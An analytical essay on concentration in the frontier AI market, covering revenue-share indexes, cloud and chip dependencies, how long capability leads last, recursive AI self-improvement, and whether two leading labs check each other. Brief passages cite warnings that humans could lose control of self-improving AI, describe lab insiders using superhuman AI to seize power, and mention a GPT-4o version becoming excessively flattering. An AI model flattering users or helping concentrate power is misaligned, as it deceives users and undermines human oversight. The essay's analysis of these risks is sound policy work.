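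Cloud resale complicates the comparison. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's Claude models to their own cloud customers. Anthropic counts such sales in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* also criticised the practice in the summer, saying that it inflates Anthropic's headline figures. If a fifth of Anthropic's reported revenue belonged to the cloud companies, its share would fall to 57.6% and the index to 5,115. OpenAI would draw level only if the cloud companies were keeping 41%. The accounting therefore affects the size of Anthropic's lead much more than the index.

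The index also does not capture changes of leader, so it can be high even when the leading firm loses its position within months. *OpenAI i Anthropic grade duopol povijesnom brzinom*, an article in the Croatian magazine *Bug*, cited estimates from early 2026 by the research institute Epoch AI that put annual revenue at about $24 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic, with xAI below $1 billion. The two-firm index was then 5,068. By the third quarter Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, but the index had risen by only about 265 points.

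All these calculations treat frontier models as a separate market. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* collects figures that the trade press has called "the AI market" for 2025, from Menlo Ventures' $37 billion of American business spending on generative AI to Gartner's forecast of $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. Anthropic's 2025 revenue equals about 12% of the smaller figure and 0.3% of the larger one. The larger figure would be a poor basis for judging competition between labs because it includes a great deal that no buyer could use in place of a frontier model, although a lab that wanted to look small would have reason to quote it.

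### Business customers

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, records which AI companies its business customers pay each month. In March 2026, 35.2% of them paid OpenAI and 30.6% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026). These widely repeated percentages are shares of Ramp's customers, not of the market, but the Mexican newspaper Ovaciones added them together and concluded that the two companies received two of every three dollars that organisations spend on AI models.

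Ramp describes its figures as percentages of businesses, so they do not measure shares of spending. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that any positive payment during the month counts, which means a firm that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $20 million. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive in this dataset.

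These percentages cannot go into an HHI either, since a firm can pay several labs. Kharazian reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, as SpaceX now calls its AI business. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% of all the businesses, or about half of those that bought AI, paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) interprets a similar overlap in the spring as a sign that many customers are not yet locked in to one lab. That seems right, since a firm that already uses two suppliers can shift work between them when one raises its prices. This makes the market more competitive than the revenue shares alone suggest.

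Ramp's sample leans towards early adopters and leaves out workers who use free tools, as Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) noted. It probably also understates Google's share. Ovaciones, citing the same March data, gives Google 4.3% of businesses and attributes the low share to confusing products and brands. Pejic's point about bundling is a simpler explanation, because a firm that gets Gemini with its office software may never pay separately for AI.

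Two venture capital firms have estimated the labs' shares of spending, and they disagree about who leads. Menlo Ventures put Anthropic at 40% and OpenAI at 27% in December 2025, according to Axios, while a16z surveyed large companies and put OpenAI at about 56%. Each firm had invested in the lab it found ahead, Menlo in Anthropic (Menlo Ventures, 2025) and a16z in OpenAI. They may both be right about what they measured, since Menlo counted only payments for programming interfaces (APIs), through which a customer's software calls a model, and left out chatbot subscriptions.

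Pejic cites a newer Menlo estimate that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on APIs. That share alone adds 3,025 to the index.

Including open-weight models lowers the index by about 400 points in an older Menlo estimate. In mid-2025, Menlo put Anthropic's share at 32%, OpenAI's at 25%, Google's at 20%, Meta's open-weight Llama models at 9% and DeepSeek's at 1%, according to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). The press release does not name the suppliers that make up the other 13%. The index is 2,131 if those suppliers are all tiny and 2,300 if they are a single firm. Without Llama and DeepSeek, the range is 2,530 to 2,738.

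| Market and date | Status of the figures | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, revenue, early 2026 | Estimates by Epoch AI | 5,068 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Unaudited; OpenAI's from private investor documents | 5,333 |
| The same, if cloud partners keep a fifth of Anthropic's revenue | Assumed fifth | 5,115 |
| The same as reported, plus Google at OpenAI's level | Assumed revenue for Google | 3,570 |
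| Business API use, mid-2025, with open-weight models | Estimates by an investor in Anthropic | 2,131 to 2,300 |
| The same, without Llama and DeepSeek | Estimates by an investor in Anthropic | 2,530 to 2,738 |

Every row is above 1,800. However, the API figures are more than a year old, and when open-weight models are included, they fall below the 2,500 threshold that the agencies used until 2023.

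Spending also understates how much people use open-weight models, because a company that downloads one and runs it on its own machines pays the developer nothing. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that only 3.6% of businesses used open-source models in August 2026. Ramp thinks the true figure is probably lower, because it counted every customer of services that route requests to many models, including closed ones. But the count may also miss firms that run downloaded models themselves, so the true figure could instead be higher.

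### Consumers

OpenAI's position is much stronger among the general public. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI told investors ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's figures are unaudited.

An HHI for consumers would not mean much, because many people use more than one assistant, and Google and Meta have usually published monthly totals for theirs, which include people who opened the app only once. Pejic still calls ChatGPT dominant with consumers but thinks its lead is shrinking quickly, since Google can offer Gemini through its search engine and on smartphones.

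More than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, which helps explain why OpenAI earns less than Anthropic despite its large audience. That audience may still give OpenAI power that revenue doesn't measure, because a company that answers a billion people's questions has some influence over what they believe.

### Capability

Nobody can calculate an HHI from test scores, because they are not shares of anything. The scores can only show how many labs are close to the top.

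The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at about 174 in late November 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Michael Parekh, 2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 on another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's closest rival at the top therefore differs between the two indexes.

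A ranking based on human preferences shows an even closer field. On the Arena leaderboard, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, listed the leading companies in March 2026 as Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481, followed by Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. By the standard chess formula, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its model about 53% of the time. They would prefer it to DeepSeek's only about 61% of the time.

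These votes probably make lower-ranked models look closer to the best than they are. Most people's questions are too easy to separate the top models, and a lab's model may be far better at research or hacking without winning many more votes. The ratings are also nine months old. Still, both the ratings and the composite scores indicate that several companies can build a model near the frontier, including some that earn little revenue from their models. For example, xAI ranked second in March, when hardly any businesses were paying for its models.

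The frontier is more concentrated by country than by lab. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Among American labs, the lead changes often. The best open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones.

### Which two?

Commentators who call the frontier a duopoly, a market led by two firms, disagree on which two. Parekh names OpenAI and Anthropic. He cites their tie on Epoch's index, their annual revenue at current rates ($81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI), and their valuations, both around $1.2 trillion. The revenue figure for OpenAI looks too high. OpenAI told investors in the autumn that the rate was about $50 billion, some $20 billion below an earlier figure, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд.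 долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи*. Quarterly revenue of $10 billion fits the lower number much better. At $50 billion, OpenAI's annual revenue would be well below Anthropic's.

Pejic, writing in *Fortune* on 4 December, names Anthropic and Google, mostly on financial grounds. He thinks cash often translates directly into better models, and Anthropic's IPO raised $107 billion, including a private placement. Google can pay for its own research and owns everything from the chips to the phones on which people use Gemini. OpenAI has larger operating losses and has postponed its listing until 2027, and Pejic doubts that the stock market would value it anywhere near its last private target of $1.25 trillion.

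Parekh and Pejic could both be right, because Parekh is describing the present and Pejic is making a forecast. But Pejic may have dismissed OpenAI too soon, since a company with a billion weekly users and a model tied for first place has plenty to offer investors, even at a lower price. The usual start-up statistics are flawed in a different way, because they exclude Google by definition. Google's revenue is therefore missing from the market in which The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* (May 2026) reported the two labs' share.

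So three companies have a good claim to one of the two places, and Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to join them in the business market because of its rapid growth and large supply of compute. The companies' size alone doesn't establish whether any two of them restrain each other.

### The companies underneath

The market is more concentrated further back in the supply chain. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips as alternatives to Nvidia's, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the chips that the three companies design. TSMC in turn depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. An HHI for the most advanced AI chip manufacturing would be close to 10,000.

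Compute is hard to divide among the labs. Google uses its data centres for search and advertising as well as for Gemini, and rents capacity to other labs. Purchase commitments are easier to compare. OpenAI's come to about $750 billion, by Parekh's unaudited count, and Anthropic's to $895.4 billion. These commitments extend over many years, and only $70 billion of Anthropic's falls due in the next twelve months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. They show how much compute a lab hopes to have, which may differ from what it gets.

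Several of the sellers also compete with the labs they supply, and own parts of them.

| Company | Labs it has invested in | What it sells to labs | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Anthropic | Cloud computing and its own chips | Gemini |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Cloud computing and its own chips | Nova |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | Cloud computing | MAI |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic | Chips | Nemotron |
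| SpaceX | xAI, which it owns outright | Data-centre capacity | Grok |

In late 2025, Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI after investing $13.75 billion, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $3 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Microsoft and Nvidia then together committed more than $15 billion to Anthropic, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reported, and Anthropic agreed to spend tens of billions on Microsoft's cloud. Some of the money invested in a lab therefore returns to the investor as payment for computing.

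A frontier lab may rely heavily on its rivals. Anthropic's prospectus lists contracts worth about $637 billion with seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI, according to Kahawatungu. Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. It also expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on compute from Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which therefore earns money when a competitor grows.

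The ordinary HHI leaves all this out because it treats every firm as fully independent. In 2000, the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a correction for cases where one firm owns a passive stake in another. It adds to the index the product of the two firms' market shares and the size of the stake. Suppose Google owned 10% of Anthropic and earned as much from AI models as OpenAI. The shares would be 27.1% for Google and 45.9% for Anthropic, and the correction would be 0.10 × 27.1 × 45.9, or about 124 points. Under the 2023 guidelines, a merger in a highly concentrated market is presumed harmful if it adds more than 100 points. A passive stake is much weaker than a merger, but it means Google loses less than an unconnected rival would when a customer leaves Gemini for Claude.

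The correction covers only ownership. It leaves out a supplier's power over a customer that has no alternative, which could matter more. Anthropic has limited that risk by spreading its contracts over seven companies, but TSMC makes nearly all the advanced chips those companies can offer.

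## Could one lab pull so far ahead that rivals cannot catch up?

Three or four American labs are close together at the top today, but one would pull ahead if it began to improve faster than the others could follow. Training costs, revenue, user data, private models and AI that speeds up AI research could all help a leader do this. Published ideas, departing staff, distillation, cheaper compute and open-weight models help the others catch up. Most of these rely on something getting out of the leading lab, so its lead depends heavily on how much it can keep to itself.

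### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it more cheaply than two. Railways are the classic example, since a second line costs about as much to lay as the first but the two must share the traffic. AI has a similar cost structure, because a lab pays a great deal to train a model and very little for each answer. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania has argued on these grounds that AI may tend towards monopoly. He adds that a lab with more users collects more data, which improves its model and attracts still more users.

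Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the *Minnesota Law Review*. They argue that followers can cheaply train models that are nearly as good, that user data no longer drives progress, and that a little market power may be useful because it rewards labs for innovating. The third argument is more about what governments should do than about whether a lead can last.

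They argue that training costs should be compared with the size of the market. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, and they cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. They put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion and the cost of answering its users at perhaps $5 billion. If spending $1 billion on training opens up more than $10 billion in sales, the market should have room for several firms.

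The final training run is only part of what it costs to stay at the frontier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If GPT-5 followed the same pattern, a $1 billion run would imply about $10 billion of research compute, which is not far below a year's revenue. Goldstein and Salib answer a similar objection about DeepSeek by saying that once somebody has done the research, anyone can repeat the result for the price of the training run. That answer works for a follower, but a lab that wants to be first still has to pay for the experiments.

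Goldstein and Salib make a stronger case that rivals can follow the leader cheaply. Performance rises very slowly with compute, roughly as a power law, so doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If performance grew with the tenth root of compute, doubling it would take 1,024 times as much compute, and a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would still reach 79% of the leader's performance. Better training methods also halve the compute needed to reach a given level about every eight months. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on the training run for its V3 model, which was well ahead of GPT-4. V3 came out about 21 months after GPT-4, not a year after, as Goldstein and Salib say.

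Goldstein and Salib doubt that user data gives a leader much advantage, because labs now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. The lab needs good problems and good virtual environments, which its engineers can build without users. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. They accept that user data could matter again for physical work, such as an electrician's, which a model might have to learn by watching and directing people.

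Revenue can still widen a lead. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists who study AI, describe a loop in which a better model earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which produce a better model. They consider it self-evident that this already happens inside individual firms. But they note that labs fund most of their spending with outside investment, which goes to whoever investors think will succeed. In 2017 Google had the money, the computing infrastructure and the key invention, yet investors still backed OpenAI and later Anthropic.

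It may be harder for another newcomer to catch up with the leaders. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared six newer labs with the incumbents. Its highest median forecast of computing power for any of the six was about one gigawatt, while OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards ten. Its highest median forecast for capital was about a tenth of OpenAI's latest funding round alone. So the current leaders may keep overtaking one another while it becomes very difficult for anyone else to join them.

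### How followers catch up

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. OpenAI and Anthropic built on it and overtook Google. Labs publish less now, but people still carry ideas from one lab to another. Anthropic's founders had worked on OpenAI's models before building their own, and Meta reportedly offered pay packages of $100 million to engineers from both companies. Experienced researchers also know about failed experiments, which papers seldom record.

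A follower can also learn from a leader's model through distillation, which requires neither a published paper nor a defecting employee. The follower asks the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so that it learns to imitate results that were expensive to produce. DeepSeek openly used answers from its own R1 to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A lab can forbid rivals from distilling its models and block suspicious accounts, but it can't easily sell answers to the public while keeping all of them from competitors.

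Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a follower needs. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the compute required for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. However, these gains may benefit large labs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who put the annual improvement at 2.5 times for frontier training and only 1.5 times at small scale. Some new methods evidently work well only with a lot of compute, so a follower with little compute may know exactly what the leader did and still gain little from it.

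In April 2026, DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 149.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh of the training compute, although it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

An eight-month lag is twice the usual one for open-weight models. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months in October 2025, so open models were not closing the gap. Chinese models, many of which are open, have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch.

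A four-month lead can still be worth a lot of money. In October 2026, open models supplied about 70% of the paid text on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, up from 32% in January. Using the marketplace's data, Nicolas (2026) calculated in *The moat is moot* that closed models still took 72% of the spending, because they cost 6.2 times as much per unit of text, up from 4.3 times in January. Nicolas attributes this to the release cycle, since OpenAI and Anthropic release new models at a median interval of eight weeks, about half the time open models need to catch up. OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. If even they pay six times as much for the newest models, the leading labs can keep their advantage while followers copy each model in turn.

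### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose capability is measured by a quantity, such as the length of task a model can complete, that doubles every four months at two labs. A lab three months ahead has 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times its rival's capability. That ratio stays the same as long as both labs improve at the same pace.

Now suppose AI-assisted research cuts the leader's doubling time to two months while the follower's stays at four. In a year the leader doubles six times and improves 64-fold, while the follower doubles three times and improves eightfold. The ratio between them grows from 1.7 to about 13 (1.7 × 64/8), and at its own pace the follower would need 15 months to reach the leader's level at the end of that year. This result assumes that the follower never obtains the faster method. If it does, the gap might hardly grow.

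For instance, the follower might be able to copy whatever the leader had three months earlier. It then stays three months behind however fast the leader moves, but the ratio of their capabilities depends on the leader's pace. If the leader's capability doubles every two months, the ratio stops growing at 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. If it doubled every month, the ratio would stop at eight.

A leader can also lengthen the delay by keeping its models private. If it keeps each model private for six months and a rival then needs three months to copy it, the delay is nine months. The rival can continue its own research in the meantime, but the ratio still climbs for 15 months and reaches about 23 before copying stops it.

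| Leader's doubling time | What the follower can do | Ratio after a year | Ratio in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Double every 4 months | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 months | Double every 4 months | 13 | Grows without limit |
| 2 months | Copy the leader after 3 months | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 month | Copy the leader after 3 months | 8 | 8 |
| 2 months | Double every 4 months, or copy after 9 months | 13 | 23 |

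### How long leads have lasted

Since GPT-4, no model has stayed in front for long. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led Epoch AI's index, for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times, but Epoch was counting models, so the total includes times when a lab overtook its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, giving OpenAI 194 consecutive days in the lead. Going by Epoch's scores and release dates, OpenAI led again for 161 days from June to November 2025. It then seems to have led from 11 December until the count ended in June 2026, with four successive models. A single lab's lead has therefore sometimes lasted about six months, several times longer than the headline figure suggests.

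These leads were often very small. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, while the uncertainty range for each model was more than ten points wide. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models were tied again in late November. These scores show no sign of one lab pulling away, but the index mostly covers publicly available models.

### When the best model stays in-house

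Goldstein and Salib's argument is about general-purpose models on the market. A lab could keep its best model for its own researchers and sell its second best. Customers would still have a choice of suppliers, and prices might keep falling, even as that lab moved well ahead in private.

Their point about training costs would partly hold. Rivals could discover the same methods independently, and the power law would still let them get fairly close with less compute. But they couldn't distil a model they had no access to, and they might not know what it could do. Their point about user data would hold fully, but it would no longer count against a lasting lead. A private model has no outside customers to learn from, and with reinforcement learning it doesn't need them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help design the training environments.

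Competition for customers limits how much a lab can withhold. If a lab is selling its second-best model and a rival releases a better one, the lab must release its best model or lose sales, and with them some of its money for compute. This pressure is strongest when several labs are close together. It weakens as the leader gets further ahead, because the leader's second-best model may then beat every rival's best.

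Labs already use new models before they sell them. OpenAI published a chart showing that its median researcher used about $150 of AI a day in June 2026 and roughly $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, guessed that the jump began in late July because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The model was out by 6 September, when he wrote, so if he is right, OpenAI's researchers had it for at most about six weeks before customers did. That is a modest head start at the current pace of progress, and some of it was probably spent on testing that a lab should do before release.

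### The research feedback loop

A private model helps a lab most if it can do AI research. Better algorithms let the lab train a more capable model with the same compute, and that model does more of the research that produces better algorithms. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company moved from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write whole files. It warns that if AI systems could build their own successors, people might be more likely to lose control of them.

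Anthropic's measurements have all risen, though the company has a commercial interest in them. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of the company's coding agent. Anthropic also reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This comparison is the most relevant to the loop, because a lab that produces eight times as much code does not necessarily learn eight times as fast.

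Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if a lab's human staff and compute stopped growing, and they multiply three quantities:

- *Return to research.* Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the authors set this at 1.
- *Effect of better algorithms on capability.* Tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. In the logarithmic units that the model uses, this gives a value of 6.5.
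- *Effect of capability on research.* This is how much more research a lab gets done when its AI improves by one ECI point. It is the hardest of the three to measure.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. The third quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. To see how close the labs are, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers no benefit at the start of that period. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point. According to the paper, even this is very likely too high, because it relies on staff members' opinions of their own productivity.

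The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had increased 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two authors called the calibration very loose and a first draft, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

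A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still help a leader. At 9% a point, each gain in algorithms leads to a further gain about 0.56 times as large, so the total is about 2.3 times the initial gain (1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + ...). In the long run, a lab with such a loop would make a little more than twice the algorithmic progress of one with the same staff and computers but no AI help. Total progress would speed up by less, because some of it comes from adding compute. The lab would also gain this advantage only over rivals without comparable AI, and the leading labs all have comparable AI at present.

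The 15% threshold also matters for rivalry, although the paper does not model two labs. Suppose two labs have equal staff and compute and learn nothing from each other, but one is slightly ahead. Below the threshold, growth slows as algorithms improve, so the follower grows faster in percentage terms and the leader's proportional lead shrinks. Above it, growth speeds up as algorithms improve, so the leader pulls away. Cunningham and colleagues do warn that an acceleration could turn relatively small gaps in technical skill into large gaps in capability and power.

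Such an acceleration might not last, for several reasons. AI may help with only part of the work. If two necessary steps each use half of the compute and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so a lab could have many AI researchers waiting for the same chips. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples, and discusses the common complaint that such agents reach only the low-hanging fruit.

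METR tested whether AI models could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR let six AI models continue from a version of March 2026, with up to $10,000 in computing and other costs, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, so few easy improvements were left. A lab's own training methods may be less thoroughly optimized than those in a public contest, which would leave more for AI to improve.

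Outsiders may not be able to tell when AI self-improvement starts to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback loop with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements compound when the number is above 1. A lab's number can pass 1 before its progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is still below 1. One lab could therefore have just passed 1 in private while the public race still looks close.

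### From a technical lead to power

The size of a capability lead depends on the scale used to measure it. A 13-fold lead would not make a lab 13 times as powerful, because a model that can complete tasks 13 times as long may be only slightly more useful to somebody who wants to win an election or build a factory. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, because work in software and mathematics is easy to check. A lab might then be far ahead at AI research and only slightly ahead at everything else.

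Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, August 2025) examines whether a lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But after AGI, growth may accelerate for a period, and a country that entered this period first would pull further and further ahead. It might end up with more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. According to Forethought's summary, the leader could do this only if it was trying hard to.

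This is the fixed delay from the worked example, applied to whole economies. Suppose the rest of the world's combined economy is always the size that the leading country's was a year earlier. To produce 99% of world output, the leader's economy would have to be 99 times as large as the rest of the world's. It would therefore have to double 6.6 times in a year, or about once every 1.8 months, whereas the world economy now takes more than twenty years to double. Growth that fast would require robots and factories that build more of themselves very quickly, and a lead in software does not provide them.

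Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. He also writes about countries, and a company would have a harder time, because suppliers could refuse to sell it the land, energy, chips and machinery it needed, and its own government could take it over. Rivals might take longer to catch up than they do today, though. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems replaced the researchers who know the secrets, since no human employee would be left to bribe or hire away. The commenter thought that a head start of years in an intelligence explosion would be enough even for a small nation, and that one of months might be, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

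A lab's leaders might be able to seize power without outgrowing anyone. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* describes how senior people in an AI project or a government could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup. Success would depend on whether those abilities could defeat a particular government's defences, and a fairly short lead might be enough if the defenders had nothing comparable.

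## Do two leading labs check each other, or share the power?

A lab's lead is most dangerous when nobody else has anything comparable, so a second lab of similar strength seems like the natural protection. How well this works depends on what the two labs would have to do to stop an abuse and whether they would want to do it.

### What a second lab adds

In the simplest economic model of price competition, two firms lower the price as much as twenty would. If both sell the same product and have the same costs, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper, each can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls until it just covers costs. Real labs have different products and costs, but the model gives some reason to think that going from one lab to two matters more than adding any later one.

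Many businesses already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic and can switch between them, whereas a monopolist's customers could only pay or go without. Governments can switch too, so an official who objects to one lab's conduct can threaten to move to the other.

A rival is unusually well placed to find a lab's faults, because it has the staff and compute to test a frontier model and a motive to publish what it finds. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results, which were unflattering to both in places. But they did this by agreement, and neither had access to the other's private models.

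Finally, each lab has to consider that the other might respond to what it does. If one slanted its chatbot's political answers, the other could offer the public an alternative. If one used its models to hack a critic, the other could help the critic. If there were only one leading lab, its victims would have to defend themselves with much weaker tools.

### Why two may still be too few

Two leading labs can compete hard for customers and still share commercial interests. Both benefit if rules are expensive for newcomers to follow, and both lose sales to models that people can download for free. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, noted that Anthropic had declined in July to endorse open-weight models and that OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, while Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to release more open-weight models.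 Anthropic has also given safety reasons for caution about open weights, and it may hold that view sincerely even if it also suits its business.

OpenAI and Anthropic also share suppliers and investors. Both answer to the US government, which is also a customer. The public elects that government but has no vote in either company.

In April 2026, the economist Noah Smith developed the worry further in *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, on his blog Noahpinion. A few months earlier, he had wondered whether AI would be like solar power or airlines, an important business with thin profits. Coding agents, which write software by themselves, made him doubt that profits would be thin. People were paying a lot for them, nearly all of the money went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up.

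Smith thought cybersecurity could entrench the two leading labs. Anthropic had just delayed the wide release of Mythos, a model that had reportedly found security holes human experts had missed for decades. Attackers and defenders each need a model at least as good as the other side's, so neither can save money by using a weaker one. Even if attackers never get the best models, defenders must still pay the labs to find the holes first. Smith expected similar arms races in trading, litigation, fraud prevention and advertising. The profits could leave a few people with most of the economy's purchasing power and, in the extreme case, with all the power in the world.

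One can object to each of these steps. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, had written that the leading edge of AI was "fiercely competitive" and had not consolidated as other industries had. Smith quotes him and accepts that fast followers might still drive profits down. Goldstein and Salib's argument that followers can cheaply get close to the leader supports Furman's view. Some later developments support it too. Google's models have stayed near the top, and xAI's new owner, SpaceX, is winning business customers. But OpenAI and Anthropic still report far more AI revenue than any other independent lab, so Smith was closer to right about revenue than about which labs could keep up.

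His cybersecurity argument also has a gap. A defender needs a model as good as the attacker's, which may not be the best available. If attackers can get only open-weight models, and these trail the best models by about four months, an older and cheaper model may be enough for much of the defensive work. Fixing a widely used program also protects everyone who runs it, so thousands of companies don't each have to pay to find the same flaws.

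The step from money to power is the weakest. States can tax a rich company, regulate it or break it up, and they have done all three to companies that seemed unassailable. In a 2014 essay for *Quartz*, Smith suggested why this might change. He argued that rulers have had to care about ordinary people partly because they needed them as soldiers, and that cheap robot armies would end that need. If he is right, the danger comes from AI's ability to replace people rulers need, and high profits are only one way to pay for replacing them.

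### OpenAI's 2026 principles

OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), made a similar contrast the same month. He wrote in *Our principles* on 26 April that future power could belong to "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" or, in a decentralised way, to people. He thought the second much better, and said OpenAI's goal was to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. On this view, a duopoly would be a version of the bad outcome, because two labs are a small handful.

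The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* pointed out that Altman left out a third possibility, a range of competing providers. His remedy is access for users, so OpenAI could stay at the centre of the industry and still present itself as decentralising power.

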